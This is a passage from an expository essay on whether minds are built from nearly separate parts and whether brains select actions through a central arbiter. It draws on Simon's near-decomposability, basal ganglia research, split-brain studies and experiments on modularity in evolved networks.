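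Components trained on one shared loss meet this condition. In the example where head office sometimes moves the extra 6 to a division that can turn it into 7, the first division refused to invest because it counted only what it kept. A component trained on the total would count the gain wherever it arose. Investing raises the average total from 10 to 12.5, so training would favour the investment, and the arbiter could step in whenever doing so helped.

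A fixed gate also avoids the problem of broken promises, even if the modules have separate payoffs. If it always overrides a module above a certain level of danger and never below it, the module can adapt to that rule. A gate that keeps learning can change its behaviour after the modules have adapted to it. With a shared loss, the prospect of such a change would not make any module hold back, but skills learned under the old gate might work badly with the new one, and the modules would have to relearn them.

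If no part of a mind has a payoff of its own, broken promises give us no reason to expect limits on an existing arbiter. Any limit would have to come from the arbiter making mistakes when overloaded, as Coase thought managers do.

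## Why might an efficient mind be built from nearly separate parts?

An arbiter is less likely to be overloaded if the parts it oversees seldom affect one another. Herbert Simon thought that complex systems usually have parts of this kind, and in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) he explained why with a story about interruptions. The story doesn't involve conflict between the parts.

### The two watchmakers

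Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and both are often interrupted by the phone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and then joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the assembly he is working on.

Suppose the phone has a 1 per cent chance of ringing at each step. Tempus finishes a watch only if he completes 1,000 steps in a row, and the chance of that is

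0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043

or about 1 in 23,000. His average attempt ends after about 100 parts. Hora needs only ten steps in a row, which he manages with a chance of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. He has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but nine out of ten attempts succeed.

Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch, because he needs about 2.3 million steps and Hora needs about 1,170. Simon estimated about 4,000 times because he counted only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, but most of those attempts succeed and take ten. At one step a minute, Hora finishes a watch in about 20 hours, and Tempus needs more than four years without a break.

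Hora's advantage depends on how often the phone rings. With one interruption in 1,000 steps, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If the phone never rings, Tempus is faster, because he needs 1,000 steps and Hora needs 1,110. Hora becomes faster once interruptions are more frequent than about one in 4,800 steps.

Simon concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. This would explain why so many natural systems consist of parts within parts, since "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve". He did not take his numbers seriously as estimates for biology.

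He applied the same idea to solving problems. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, he needs only about 500. Similarly, a mind should learn faster if it can tell which of its parts are working well than if it can only judge the performance of the whole.

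### Parts within parts, with or without a boss

Simon used "hierarchy" for any system made of subsystems that are themselves made of subsystems, and "formal hierarchy" for the special case in which each subsystem has a boss. In the broad sense, even a diamond is a hierarchy, because it consists of carbon atoms, which consist of smaller particles. "Nesting" is a clearer word for the broad sense, since a hierarchy in Coase's or Williamson's sense needs someone whose orders the others follow.

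Even if Simon was right that complex minds will be nested, they may or may not have an arbiter. Hora's watch is nested with no part in charge, whereas Alexander the Great's empire was nested and had a ruler. Simon noted that when Alexander died, the empire broke up into some of the major units from which it had been assembled, so each of those units could hold together without him.

### Fast within parts, slow between them

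Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part, but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, but only thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out.

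Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each cubicle's temperature an hour from now is a weighted average of the four present temperatures, using the weights in its row:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.72 − 2ε | 0.28 | ε | ε |
| **A2** | 0.28 | 0.72 − 2ε | ε | ε |
| **B1** | ε | ε | 0.72 − 2ε | 0.28 |
| **B2** | ε | ε | 0.28 | 0.72 − 2ε |

The two-by-two blocks at top left and bottom right each describe what happens inside one room. The other two blocks contain only the small number ε, which links the rooms. If ε were zero, the rooms would be independent.

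Let ε be 0.01. Each hour, the difference between two cubicles in the same room shrinks to 0.44 − 2ε = 0.42 of what it was. The difference between the two rooms' average temperatures shrinks only to 1 − 4ε = 0.96 of what it was. The temperatures therefore change as follows:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| After 5 hours | 24.1 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| After 100 hours | 20.1 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

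Ando and Simon showed in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961) that we can treat such a system as the sum of two simpler ones. In the first, each part settles as if the others did not exist. In the second, a single number stands for each part, and these numbers slowly adjust to one another. Room A's average would change in the same way if B's cubicles had started at 15 each instead of 18 and 12. After a few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest.

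This is an approximation. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed how its accuracy depends on the strongest coupling between parts and on how tightly each part is connected internally. Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, measure coupling as the share of a matrix's total weight that lies between the blocks. That share is 2 per cent in the example, but it would be 29 per cent if we had wrongly grouped A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. Meyer and Wessell set no cut-off below which a system counts as nearly decomposable.

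Meyer and Wessell also use the theory in reverse, finding groups in data by looking for values that move together. Researchers might similarly find the parts of a mind by disturbing it and recording which signals settle together, but this would not necessarily show whether one part controlled the others.

Suppose B still responds to A as before, but A no longer responds to B. Both rooms end up at 25 degrees, A's starting average, instead of meeting halfway at 20. Heat cannot flow like this, but signals in a brain can travel one way. The link from A to B is as weak as it was, yet A alone determines where the system ends up. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, describes the long-run outcome using a weight for each block, α and β. Both weights are one half when the rooms influence each other equally, but α is 1 and β is 0 when only A influences B.

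Near-decomposability makes an arbiter's job easier, because it needs only a summary from each part. If a system has 100 elements in ten parts, the arbiter can read ten numbers instead of 100. Bargaining becomes easier too, since the 100 elements form 4,950 pairs and the ten parts form only 45. Like the telephone in Coase's article, near-decomposability makes both methods easier, so it does not automatically favour an arbiter. The summaries are less useful before the parts have settled. After one hour, the cubicles in room A still differ by 4.2 degrees, so the room's average might mislead an arbiter that had to act at once.

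Simon allowed for parts that interact strongly with many others. In an economy, for example, consumption is closely linked to most industries. A mind could have an arbiter with strong links to every part and still be nearly decomposable in other respects.

### Two advisers and a selector

Bisin and Iantchev ask whether evolution would favour a mind of this kind. In their modular design, a selector follows whichever of two advisory modules comes closer to its own reference point. They compare this with a connected design, in which all three modules interact to produce a single action. In their illustration, both designs have twelve nodes and differ only in one link between the two advisory modules.

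The comparison rests on three assumptions:

- **Mutation.** Harmful mutations are rare, and offspring inherit them. In the connected design, every one of them makes the agent's action worse. In the modular design, a faulty adviser does no harm if the other adviser and the selector are sound, because the selector follows the sound advice. A faulty selector does no harm if both advisers recommend the best action.
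- **Energy.** The modular design uses no more energy than the connected one and may use less, because it has fewer connections. Bisin and Iantchev cite an estimate that signalling between neurons accounts for over three quarters of the brain's energy use.
- **Precision.** The connected design can respond to smaller changes in the environment.

In a stable environment, precision does not matter, and Bisin and Iantchev prove that the modular population grows faster in the long run even if both designs use the same amount of energy. With the same mutations, a modular agent leaves at least as many descendants as a connected one, and sometimes more.

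The advantage may be very small, however. In their numerical example, the mutation rate is 1 in 10,000 per generation. At that rate, with equal energy use, the modular population could grow at most about 0.01 per cent faster per generation. This is because undamaged agents with the connected design reproduce just as fast as modular ones, and only 1 in 10,000 of their offspring has a new harmful mutation. The modular population would need about 7,000 generations to double relative to the connected one.

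The result is less clear if the environment switches between two states and only the connected design can adjust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a connected agent leaves 1.00 offspring in either state, while a modular agent leaves 1.05 in the state it is suited to and 0.97 in the other. If the states alternate, the modular population grows by a factor of 1.05 × 0.97 ≈ 1.02 over two generations, so it outgrows the connected one. If the 0.97 fell to 0.93, the factor would be about 0.98 and the modular population would shrink relative to the connected one.

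Bisin and Iantchev prove that the modular design wins if its precision is above a critical level and loses if its precision is low enough. They set the critical level at the point where modular agents do at least as well as connected ones in both states. A modular agent without mutations gains nothing from being robust to them, so it can do as well as a connected one only by saving energy. Their proof for a changing environment therefore depends on the assumption about energy.

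### Why the modules keep disagreeing

In the numerical example with a stable environment, 63 per cent of agents have modules that do not all share the same reference action, but only about 0.1 per cent of agents fail to choose the best action. The disagreement persists because a fault in a module that the selector never follows does not reduce the number of offspring, so natural selection cannot remove it.

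When the environment switches every generation, the share of agents with internal conflict rises to 78 per cent, and between 45 and 90 per cent choose an action that is not best for the current state. Bisin and Iantchev argue that conflict is useful in this environment because it prepares the population for changes that agents cannot detect. If an agent's two advisers suit different states, changing only the selector can switch the agent from one action to the other.

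This is plausible, but the example doesn't show that conflict is useful. An agent suited to the first state leaves 1.03 offspring in that state and 0.98² × 1.03 in the other. An agent suited to the second state has the same numbers in reverse, and one that always takes a middle course leaves 0.98 × 1.03 in each. Over a full cycle of two generations, all three multiply by 0.98² × 1.03², or about 1.02. Selection therefore favours none of these actions over the others, and the variety could persist even if it had no benefit.

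The modules survive or die with the agent, so their differences don't involve cheating. An arbiter can leave these differences in place for thousands of generations because it only needs to choose well between the modules.

### How much the assumptions decide

The result for stable environments depends heavily on the assumption that every mutation harms the connected design. It is hard to see why one extra link between two advisers would make every mutation harmful. The modular design is robust because it has a spare adviser. A connected network could also contain spare circuits, so a fairer comparison would give both designs the same amount of backup.

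Bisin and Iantchev present their result as support for models such as Shefrin and Thaler's planner and doers. In their version, the planner can only choose between its advisers' proposals. If it wanted to spend 40 and they proposed 25 and 100, it would have to settle for 25.

Bisin and Iantchev build the selector into their modular design from the start. They do not compare this design with one in which two advisers settle their disagreements without a selector, so we cannot infer from their model whether evolution favours a selector over bargaining. They do cite simulations in which artificial organisms evolved a module that switched between seeking food and seeking water, and they suggest the anterior cingulate cortex as a possible selector in the human brain.

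### When separate parts are a disadvantage

Evolution mostly modifies organisms that already work, and the regions of a brain develop together in one embryo, whereas Simon's watchmaker Hora joins finished parts according to a plan. No ancestor of ours had a finished visual system to which memory was later added. Simon expected biologists to object, and replied that his argument requires only stable intermediate forms, not a plan. This reply works better for the first multicelled organisms, which formed from cells that could already live alone, than for brains.

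Simon (2002) argues in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness faster under ordinary mutation and selection. This argument does not depend on assembly. Suppose 1 in 100 mutations improves the part it affects. If that part hardly influences the others, the whole organism benefits. But if it is closely tied to nine other parts, and the change has a 20 per cent chance of harming each, only 13 per cent of these improvements leave the other parts unharmed, or about 1 in 750 mutations.

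But some improvements require several parts to change together. Suppose two parts can each work in an old way or a new way. The organism's payoff is 5 if both use the old way, 8 if both use the new way and 2 if they differ. If the parts change one at a time, the first change reduces the payoff from 5 to 2, so selection or learning will tend to reverse it. A strong link between the parts, or an arbiter, could make them change together. Williamson thought markets handle this kind of joint adaptation badly.

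We may also overestimate how common nearly decomposable systems are. Simon acknowledged that if some complex systems are not nested, they may largely escape our notice because we cannot remember or calculate enough to understand them. We are likely to make this mistake with brains because, as he noted, nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. Two brain regions that look separate may therefore still be closely coupled.

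The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, calls it "a little optimistic" to hope that connections across parts matter less. He argues that these connections are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict. In the building, doubling a temperature difference doubles the flow of heat, but a brain can respond to a small signal with a sudden large change. A parent may sleep through hours of traffic noise and wake at a baby's first cry. An arbiter that overrode the other parts only once a month would also seem weakly connected to them on average, even if they obeyed it every time.

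## Do brains select actions through a central arbiter?

The parts of a brain all depend on one set of muscles, however weakly they are linked. A hungry and thirsty rat cannot walk towards food and water in opposite directions, and it should approach neither if a hawk's shadow passes over. In *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) used the term "selection problem" for cases where two or more systems need a resource that they cannot use at the same time. They argued that vertebrates solve this problem with a central selector, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain. If they are right, vertebrate brains have unified control in the first of the three senses distinguished earlier, in which one mechanism selects the agent's actions.

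### The wiring argument

The competing systems could settle matters without a selector if each one inhibited all the others, so that the most active system silenced the rest. With *n* systems, this takes

*n*(*n* − 1)

connections. A central selector needs only one connection from each system and one back to it, or 2*n* in total.

| Competing systems | Connections with mutual inhibition | Connections with a selector | Added by one more system, mutual inhibition | Added by one more system, selector |
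|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 | 200 | 2 |

The saving resembles the one Coase saw in replacing many contracts with a single employment contract. But Coase also counted the cost of management, whereas these figures leave out the selector's internal workings. The selector has to compare its inputs, and Redgrave and colleagues suggest that it does so partly through mutual inhibition inside the basal ganglia.

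In that case, many of the connections have only moved to where they can be short. Suppose a connection across the brain takes 20 units of resources to build and run, and a local one takes 1. With 100 systems, mutual inhibition across the brain takes 198,000 units. A selector needs 4,000 for its long connections and up to 9,900 for its local ones, or at most 13,900. The selector still needs far less, but because its wiring is shorter, not because it makes fewer comparisons.

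A brain could also save connections without a selector. Every system could excite a shared pool of inhibitory cells, which would dampen all the systems equally until only the most active one was left. This also takes 2*n* connections, but the pool doesn't compare the systems. The wiring argument is therefore a good reason to expect some kind of hub in a large brain, but the hub need not select the action.

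Prescott, in *Modelling Natural Intelligence*, suggests that the resources needed for connections may have forced vertebrates to evolve central selectors as their brains grew, while jellyfish manage largely without them. Redgrave and colleagues argue that if selection has its own circuitry, evolution can improve an animal's eyesight or gait without disrupting how it switches between activities. Their argument is much like Simon's case for nearly separate parts.

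### Releasing one action from inhibition

The basal ganglia are thought to select an action by removing a block on it:

1. Systems that could start an action send commands to the brain's motor centres. Many also send a signal to the striatum, the main entrance to the basal ganglia, and the strength of this signal reflects how urgent the action is.
2. At rest, the output neurons of the basal ganglia fire continuously and inhibit the motor centres, so the commands have little effect.
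3. A strong signal in one channel leads the striatum to inhibit that channel's output neurons. They pause, and the motor centre can respond to the command it was already receiving.
4. Another entrance, the subthalamic nucleus, excites the output neurons broadly, which keeps the other channels blocked.

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave modelled this combination of focused inhibition and broad excitation in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia*. Suppose the output of each channel is 5 at rest, and feeding has an urgency of 6, drinking 3 and escape 1. The broad signal raises every channel by 0.7 times the total urgency of 10, or 7, and the focused signal lowers each channel by twice its own urgency. The outputs are then 0 for feeding, 6 for drinking and 10 for escape, so feeding can go ahead and the other two actions are blocked more firmly than at rest. If a shadow raises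 the urgency of escape to 12, the output for escape falls to 0 and the output for feeding rises to 7.7, so the animal stops eating and runs.

A selector that always followed the strongest signal would switch too often. A few mouthfuls would make the rat slightly less hungry than thirsty, and a few sips would reverse the order. Redgrave and colleagues propose that feedback strengthens whichever action is under way. If feedback added 2 to the urgency of eating, the rat would keep eating until its hunger was more than 2 below its thirst.

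Prescott, Gurney and colleagues (2002), in *The Robot Basal Ganglia*, used a model of this kind to control a mobile robot, which could switch between activities in an orderly way. This is evidence that such a circuit can select actions, but not that animals use it.

Even on this account, the selector is not quite a single arbiter. People can walk and chew gum at once, so different muscle groups need separate selections. Redgrave and colleagues think the same circuit repeats at several levels, selecting a general activity such as feeding, then an action, then a movement. They also say that some kind of selection probably happens throughout the brain, not only in the basal ganglia.

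### What happens when researchers interfere with the output

The older evidence for the theory came largely from damaged or drugged brains. Rats without most of their forebrain still eat, groom and defend themselves, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these activities. When researchers used drugs to remove inhibition from a midbrain area that directs head movements, rats seemed unable to resist turning towards and biting anything that touched their whiskers. Animals that have lost most of their dopamine, a chemical the basal ganglia depend on, hardly move unless something very striking happens.

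Experiments on monkeys fit the theory less well. In *Motor sequences and the basal ganglia* (2010), researchers silenced the main motor output of the basal ganglia in two monkeys. The monkeys' reaches became slower and less accurate, to almost the same degree in well-practised and random sequences. In *The globus pallidus pars interna in goal oriented and routine behaviors*, two other monkeys could no longer learn which of two new targets brought more reward. They still chose between familiar targets as well as before, but more slowly.

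A monkey can therefore make a familiar choice without this output. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition* proposes that this is because the basal ganglia and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, each run their own competition between actions. Either can decide alone, though the cortex usually takes longer. After learning, the two normally favour the same action and decide faster together, but they slow each other down if they disagree.

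Magnusson and Leventhal (2021), in *Revisiting the "Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery"*, point out that surgically destroying part of the basal ganglia's output helps both patients who move too little and patients who move too much. If that output only held movements back, the surgery should make the second group worse.

Recent recordings show that the output of the basal ganglia is more complicated than a gate that opens and shuts. Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, recorded 646 output neurons in 17 mice that reached through a slit for a food pellet, pulled it back and handled it. Of these neurons, 72 per cent fired less during at least one phase of the task, and 88 per cent fired more during at least one phase. The same neuron might pause while the mouse reached and fire faster while it handled the food. This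 fits the idea that the output releases one movement while suppressing others, but at a much finer scale than a choice between feeding and drinking.

Falasconi and colleagues also trained mice to press a lever after a flash of light. When they artificially activated the output neurons, the mice pressed later, and the longer the extra firing lasted, the longer the delay.

Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, found nearly the opposite in mice reaching for water. The output neurons as a group became more active during the reach. Silencing them with light suppressed reaching, and a pause of 12.5 milliseconds was enough to abort a movement. Activating them made the reach faster without changing the order of its parts.

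The recordings are easier to reconcile than the interventions. Falasconi and colleagues also saw more increases than pauses, so the average could rise even if the pauses released the movement. Silencing the whole output might stop a reach by releasing many incompatible movements at once. It is harder to see why activating a brake would speed the reach up. The two teams used different tasks and stimulated at different times, and Falasconi and colleagues targeted neurons linked to one forelimb centre. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

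*The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* proposes a theory without a gate, in which increases and decreases in basal ganglia output together shape how a target region responds to its other inputs. The basal ganglia would then affect how an animal moves as well as which movement it makes, so a change in speed would be weak evidence about selection.

### Competition spread across the cortex

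The neuroscientist Paul Cisek thinks animals choose between actions while they are still working out how to perform them. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, give the example of a mouse running towards an obstacle. At first it can head straight on, a compromise between passing on the left and passing on the right. As it gets closer, heading straight on would take it into the obstacle, so it has to choose a side.

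In their theory, regions across the cortex represent the available movements, and these representations inhibit each other. Expected reward, rules and other considerations strengthen the representations of different movements in different regions. No region has final authority. Whichever region first commits strongly enough to a movement pulls the others with it, which settles the decision. They call the result a "distributed consensus".

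The theory predicts that movements compete more strongly when they are less alike. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier tested this by recording from the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, while monkeys chose between targets worth different amounts of juice. When there was only one target, the size of the reward made no difference to the cells' activity. When there were two, a cell that was most active for one target became less active as the other target's reward rose. This effect was much stronger when the targets were 120 or 180 degrees apart than when they were 60 degrees apart. The angle between the targets doesn't change how much juice each is worth, so the result suggests that the movements compete, not just the rewards.

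We cannot tell from the activity of premotor cells where the competition is settled, since a selector elsewhere could change that activity. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier suggest that the cortex might choose between reaching for one object and reaching for another, while the basal ganglia might choose between reaching, running and doing nothing.

Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, recorded 736 neurons in the cortex and basal ganglia of two monkeys doing the same task. Fifteen tokens jumped one by one from the centre of a screen to one of two targets, and the monkey had to guess which target would end up with more. It could wait for better evidence or save time by guessing early. Activity in the premotor and motor cortex followed both the evidence and the growing urgency to decide. In the globus pallidus, which contains one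 of the basal ganglia's output nuclei, activity mainly followed urgency.

As the premotor cortex approached commitment to a movement, output neurons in the globus pallidus increasingly distinguished left from right movements. Thura and colleagues infer that the two regions reinforce each other until one movement prevails. An arbiter that received the options and selected one should show the choice first, but here the choice seems to emerge from a loop between the regions. However, the researchers recorded most of the cells at different times, so they cannot establish which region was driving the other.

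Eye movements seem to involve a division of labour too. In *Parallel basal ganglia and frontal cortical outputs differentially encode context-dependent evaluation* (Yoshida, Krauzlis and Hikosaka, 2026), three monkeys accepted or rejected a series of offers. Output neurons in the basal ganglia reflected how an offer ranked among those available in that setting, while neurons in the frontal eye field, a part of the cortex, reflected whether the monkey accepted it. Signals from both areas meet in the superior colliculus, which helps to drive eye movements.

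### Control with no top

Huang and Bechtel (2020), in *A Phylogenetic Perspective on Distributed Decision-Making Mechanisms*, argue that animals have many control mechanisms that influence one another without a chain of command, an arrangement they call a heterarchy. The small jellyfish *Aglantha* has no brain, but it has at least fourteen neural mechanisms that each produce different behaviour. A ring of neurons around its bell sets the rhythm for slow swimming and also triggers a fast escape when the tentacles are touched. When the jellyfish catches food, another circuit briefly stops the slow swimming.

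The medicinal leech has a brain in its head, but it chooses between swimming and crawling in 21 clusters of about 400 neurons each along its body. Different clusters can favour different movements, and the connections between them coordinate the whole body. This is good evidence that a body can move as a unit without an arbiter. But a leech has few options to choose from, and by the wiring argument, an arbiter should save little wiring when there are few competitors.

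Huang and Bechtel point to the vertebrate hypothalamus, where groups of neurons regulate feeding in response to hormones from fat and the stomach. They accept that the basal ganglia help to select actions, but argue that the whole network makes the decision, since other regions evaluate the actions first and the basal ganglia merely combine the results and pick the strongest.

This is a stronger objection to a central judge than to a central selector. An auctioneer settles who gets a painting without deciding what it is worth to each bidder. Huang and Bechtel also use "decision" broadly enough to include a thermostat switching on a furnace, so it is almost true by definition that decisions happen all over the body. Experiments can test their more substantial claim that no mechanism can overrule all the others.

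### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Suppose a monkey is about to reach left, and its premotor cortex clearly favours that movement. While recording from the cortex, researchers change the output of the basal ganglia to the pattern that normally accompanies a reach right. In separate trials, they silence that output.

| Account | Pushing the output towards "right" | Silencing the output |
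|---|---|---|
| Central selection | The monkey reaches right while the cortex still favours left | Choices fail or become erratic |
| Competition across regions | The monkey reaches right only if the cortex changes too | Choices continue, perhaps more slowly |
| Control with no top | The effect differs from one kind of conflict to another | Some conflicts are resolved as before |

Pushing the output towards "right" tests for an arbiter in the way described earlier. The experiments on reaching mice do not settle whether the output acts as an arbiter, because the mice had one main action to perform. A delayed lever press shows that the output can delay a movement, but not that it chooses between movements.

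In *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, Cho, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) studied mice that had to gather evidence before choosing between two options. Inhibiting one pathway in the striatum shifted activity in the anterior cingulate cortex towards one choice, and inhibiting a second pathway shifted it towards the other. The basal ganglia can evidently influence the competition in the cortex. But since the cortical signals changed too, the result fits a shared competition at least as well as it fits a separate arbiter.

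The evidence now favours the view that the brain chooses between two similar movements through a competition shared between the cortex and the basal ganglia. A central selector is still plausible for switches between quite different activities, such as eating and fleeing. In monkeys, researchers have mostly studied choices between similar movements, because these are easier to repeat hundreds of times.

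### When the two halves of the brain are cut apart

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the cortex. The operation lets researchers study how action changes when communication between two large parts of a brain becomes very difficult.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found that the two halves of the brain could respond separately after surgeons had cut the main connection between them. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left half usually controls speech. If the word "spoon" appeared on the left of a screen, a patient might say he had seen nothing while his left hand picked out a spoon. Soon after the operation, some patients' hands worked against each other, with one doing up a button and the other undoing it.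 Such conflicts usually faded, and in daily life most patients behaved much like anyone else.

Later experiments suggest that the two halves of a split brain can choose movements separately but still share some of the mechanisms for carrying them out. In 1996, Elizabeth Franz and colleagues asked patients to draw a different shape with each hand at the same time. Most people find this hard because each hand distorts the other's drawing. The patients' hands did not interfere in this way, but they still moved in time with each other.

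In 1994, Harold Pashler and colleagues gave split-brain patients two quick tasks, one for each half of the brain. When the second task followed closely on the first, the second response was delayed, as it is in other people. The two responses seemed to be queuing for something that the surgery had left intact. Ordinary people slow down further if the two tasks follow conflicting rules, such as pressing the upper key for a symbol in one task and the lower key for the same symbol in the other. In 1998, Richard Ivry and colleagues found that conflicting rules made little difference to a split-brain patient. They concluded that each half of his brain had selected its own response, and that the responses queued only to be started. On that reading, what the halves share is closer to a mechanism that starts responses one at a time than to an arbiter that chooses between them.

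Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook picture in 2017. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. Both patients could report whether and where an object had appeared on either side of the visual field, using either hand or speech. But they could not compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception without creating two conscious agents.

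Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and two colleagues replied in 2018 that unified responses have other explanations. Each half of the brain has some control over the hand on its own side. The halves can also cue each other through the body. If one half moves the eyes towards an object, the other can detect the movement and answer correctly without having seen the object. Michael Corballis and colleagues suggested instead that connections below the cortex, which surgeons do not cut, could carry simple information such as an object's location. In 2020, researchers from several sides of the dispute published a joint review that did not settle the question.

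These explanations matter for action selection, whatever we think about consciousness. If the halves of the brain cue each other through eye movements, two separate systems are coordinating without an internal arbiter. If information crosses below the cortex, a common selector there may receive signals from both halves. Each half has its own basal ganglia, which makes them a less obvious candidate for this selector.

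A small remaining connection may also be enough to keep the two halves of the brain coordinated. In 2025, Tyler Santander and colleagues reported brain scans of patients whose corpus callosum had been cut. After a complete cut, activity in the two halves was much less coordinated than normal. Coordination looked almost normal in one patient whose surgeons had left about a centimetre of fibres at the back. Older studies of patients who seemed unusually unified may therefore be misleading if nobody checked whether the cut was complete.

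Even if every action in a healthy brain passed through one selector, the selector would not need its own preferences, and hunger and thirst could still favour different actions.

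## When do evolved and trained networks become modular?

Researchers can raise the penalty for each connection in an artificial network and see how the network evolves, which anatomists cannot do with a brain. These experiments concern a step before the choice between an arbiter and a coalition, because a network needs distinguishable parts before those parts can have conflicts to settle.

### Separate wiring and separate work

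A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with many connections inside them and few between them. The usual measure, *Q*, is the share of connections that fall inside groups, minus the share we would expect if the same units were connected at random. Suppose there are two equal groups, and each unit connects to every unit in its own group and to a fraction *p* of the units in the other. Random wiring would put half of the connections inside groups, so

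*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2

If *p* is 1, *Q* is 0. If *p* is 0.1, *Q* is 0.41, and with two equal groups it can never exceed 0.5.

Functional modularity concerns what the groups do. A group is specialised if it handles one part of the task and little else. Researchers test this by disabling the group, or by checking which parts of the task they can decode from its activity.

A network can be wired as separate modules without dividing the work between them. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) trained networks with two groups of 25 units. Each group received one handwritten digit, and the network had to report one of the two digits, depending on whether they were both odd, both even or one of each. Each group could have recognised its own digit and sent the other a single bit indicating whether it was odd or even. But the groups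 specialised only weakly, even when *Q* was above 0.4. At that level, about 60 connections run in each direction, easily enough to carry more than one bit.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that two functions can also be separate when they pass through the same units, because they can rely on different connections. A measure that sorts units into groups would miss this division.

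### Changing goals and charges for connections

Simulated evolution tends to produce tangled networks when the goal stays the same. The forum post *Evolution of Modularity* contrasts them with living things, whose proteins and organs often keep their function when moved or recombined. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that changing goals could explain the difference. They evolved logic circuits and switched the goal every 20 generations, for example between these two:

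(*x* XOR *y*) AND (*z* XOR *w*)

(*x* XOR *y*) OR (*z* XOR *w*)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The goals share both XOR subgoals, so a circuit that computes each subgoal separately can switch between goals by changing only its last step. Circuits became modular when they evolved under such changing goals, but not under a fixed goal.

Later work found that bacterial metabolic networks are more modular in species whose environments change more often. But nobody knows how many natural environments change in a way that preserves the subgoals, or whether they change quickly enough.

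In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalized connections instead. Their networks received eight pixels and had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right sides. In one treatment, only accuracy affected which networks reproduced. In the other, a penalty equal to the sum of a network's squared connection lengths also counted, though in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks. One connection of length 3 therefore added as much to the penalty as nine of length 1. They ran each treatment 50 times, with 25,000 generations per run.

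| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues used only networks that had already mastered the first goal.

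They also searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity, and found perfect networks at both high and low levels of modularity. Selection for accuracy alone therefore gave modular networks no advantage. But the perfect networks with the lowest cost were highly modular.

Networks also became modular when the penalty was on the number of connections rather than their length. Without a penalty, they did not become modular even when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one.

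These networks were tiny, with at most 23 units, and the main task divided neatly into left and right. Even so, in 44 per cent of the trials with a charge, the network did not separate the two sides. The charge also raised *Q* on a task that required combining information from all eight pixels. Modular structure is therefore weak evidence that the task has separate parts.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that a connection cost also led networks to evolve modules within modules. Without that cost, networks did not evolve this nested structure even when the task had it. "Hierarchy" in the title means nesting, as in Simon's work.

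### Is a wiring charge a transaction cost?

A penalty on connections resembles a transaction cost because it discourages interaction between parts. A connection tends to survive only if it improves the network's accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty, much as Coase's firm keeps a transaction inside only while that is cheaper than using the market. This comparison is an inference, since the experiments were about biological evolution.

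Unlike the parties to a transaction, the two nodes joined by a connection do not bargain over it, and they can neither refuse it nor keep the gains. The penalty for the connection falls on the whole network, which leaves fewer offspring.

The penalty on connections also has a different effect from the one Williamson described. It makes parts of a network less dependent on each other, rather than bringing dependent parts under one authority. If a network can cut the connection through which two parts interfere, it can end the conflict without a bargain or an arbiter.

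A penalty on connections cannot remove all of them, because the parts still share an output. In the pixel task, a perfect network has to combine the left and right answers, but a fixed rule such as AND is enough, and no part has to overrule another. A harder case would be a network with two parts whose outputs lead to incompatible actions. Researchers could let such a network evolve either direct connections between the parts or a central gate, penalize both, and see which survives.

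### Clusters and duplicated skills in trained networks

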